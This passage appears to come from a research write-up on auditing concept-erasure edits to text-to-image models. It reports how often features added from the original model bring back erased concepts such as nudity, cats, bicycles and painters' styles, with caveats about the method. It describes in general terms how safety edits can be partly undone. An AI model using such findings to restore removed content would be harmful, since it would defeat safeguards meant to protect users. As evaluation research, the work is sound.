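| ESD-u | 25 | 8% | 48% | 0% |
| UCE | 22 | 55% | 59% | 5% |
| SPEED | 19 | 42% | 74% | 0% |
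| MACE | 26 | 35% | 77% | 0% |

The main results report the better of the two rules for each combination, which gives 48% to 77% for nudity. The team chose the better rule after seeing results on the same test pictures, so these figures are somewhat too favourable to the audit. Each picture also changes a result by 4 to 6 percentage points, so the edits are too close to rank. The gap between the selected and random features is still far too large to be due to chance.

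The result for ESD-u, the only one of the six edits that leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged, depended on the choice of rule. None of its thirteen concepts met the team's standard for recovery under the first rule, but five did under the second, including nudity. That standard includes beating the random features by at least 20 points. Someone who used only the first rule could have concluded that edits outside cross-attention resist this kind of test.

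### Why most styles did not return

When the better rule is used for each combination, 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity met the standard, compared with 5 of the 19 for styles. All five of those style combinations were for the painter Georges Seurat. Van Gogh's style returned in at most 15% of pictures, and Monet's in none.

Even the Seurat result is doubtful. The classifier had to choose among 40 named artists and a few general labels, and Seurat was the closest match for any picture made of dots. When Shi and colleagues added the label "a pointillist painting", the recovery rate after ESD-x fell from 94% to 19%, while the rate for the original model's Seurat pictures fell only from 88% to 75%. The added features apparently restored the dots more than Seurat's way of composing a picture.

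The low rates for other styles don't show that the edits removed those styles. A learned embedding recovered Van Gogh's style after ESD-x in every test picture. Adding the average difference between the original model's activations, without selecting features, recovered Monet's style after ESD-u in 88% of pictures. The team says a failed test applies only to the directions, places and strengths it tried.

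### What the added features supply

A successful recovery also has more than one possible explanation, because the added features carry information about the concept from the original model. Shi and colleagues showed that these features can introduce a cat the prompt didn't ask for, using a model from which ESD-x had removed cats. When they added the cat features while asking for a dog, a detector found a cat in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 2 without the features and 3 with random ones.

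The test adds the same direction at every position in the picture, though, so the direction can't specify where a cat's ears or legs go. When a complete cat appears, the arrangement of its parts must come from the edited model. The model might still retain information about what cats look like, or it might build one from information about other animals.

Often only part of the concept returns. Some pictures contained fur but no cat, and in many bicycle pictures repeated frames filled the scene in place of the person the prompt asked for. Detectors can count such pictures as successes. In a sample of cat pictures made after a UCE edit, three people recognised a cat in 12 of 20 pictures with the selected features and 2 of 20 with random ones. Ten of the 20 pictures with the selected features also matched the rest of the prompt.

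Shi and colleagues made several choices in the main study after seeing test results, so they ran a new test on cats erased with UCE, with every setting fixed in advance. The selected features produced a detectable cat in 7 of 48 pictures, and random features produced none. The main study's rate for the same concept and edit was 76%, but it counted only scenes in which the original model drew a clear cat. In the new test, the original model drew one in only 21 of the 48. Selecting features by a different method, from the earlier SAeUron, recovered cats in 21 of 48 pictures, compared with 8 for the audit's own selection in that comparison. The audit's result is therefore, like an attack success rate, a lower bound on what a better choice of features could recover.

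Shi and colleagues also tried the audit on one newer generator, FLUX.1-schnell, after using double projection to remove the English springer, a dog breed. The breed appeared in 6 of 48 pictures with no features added, 8 with random features added and 11 with the selected features added.
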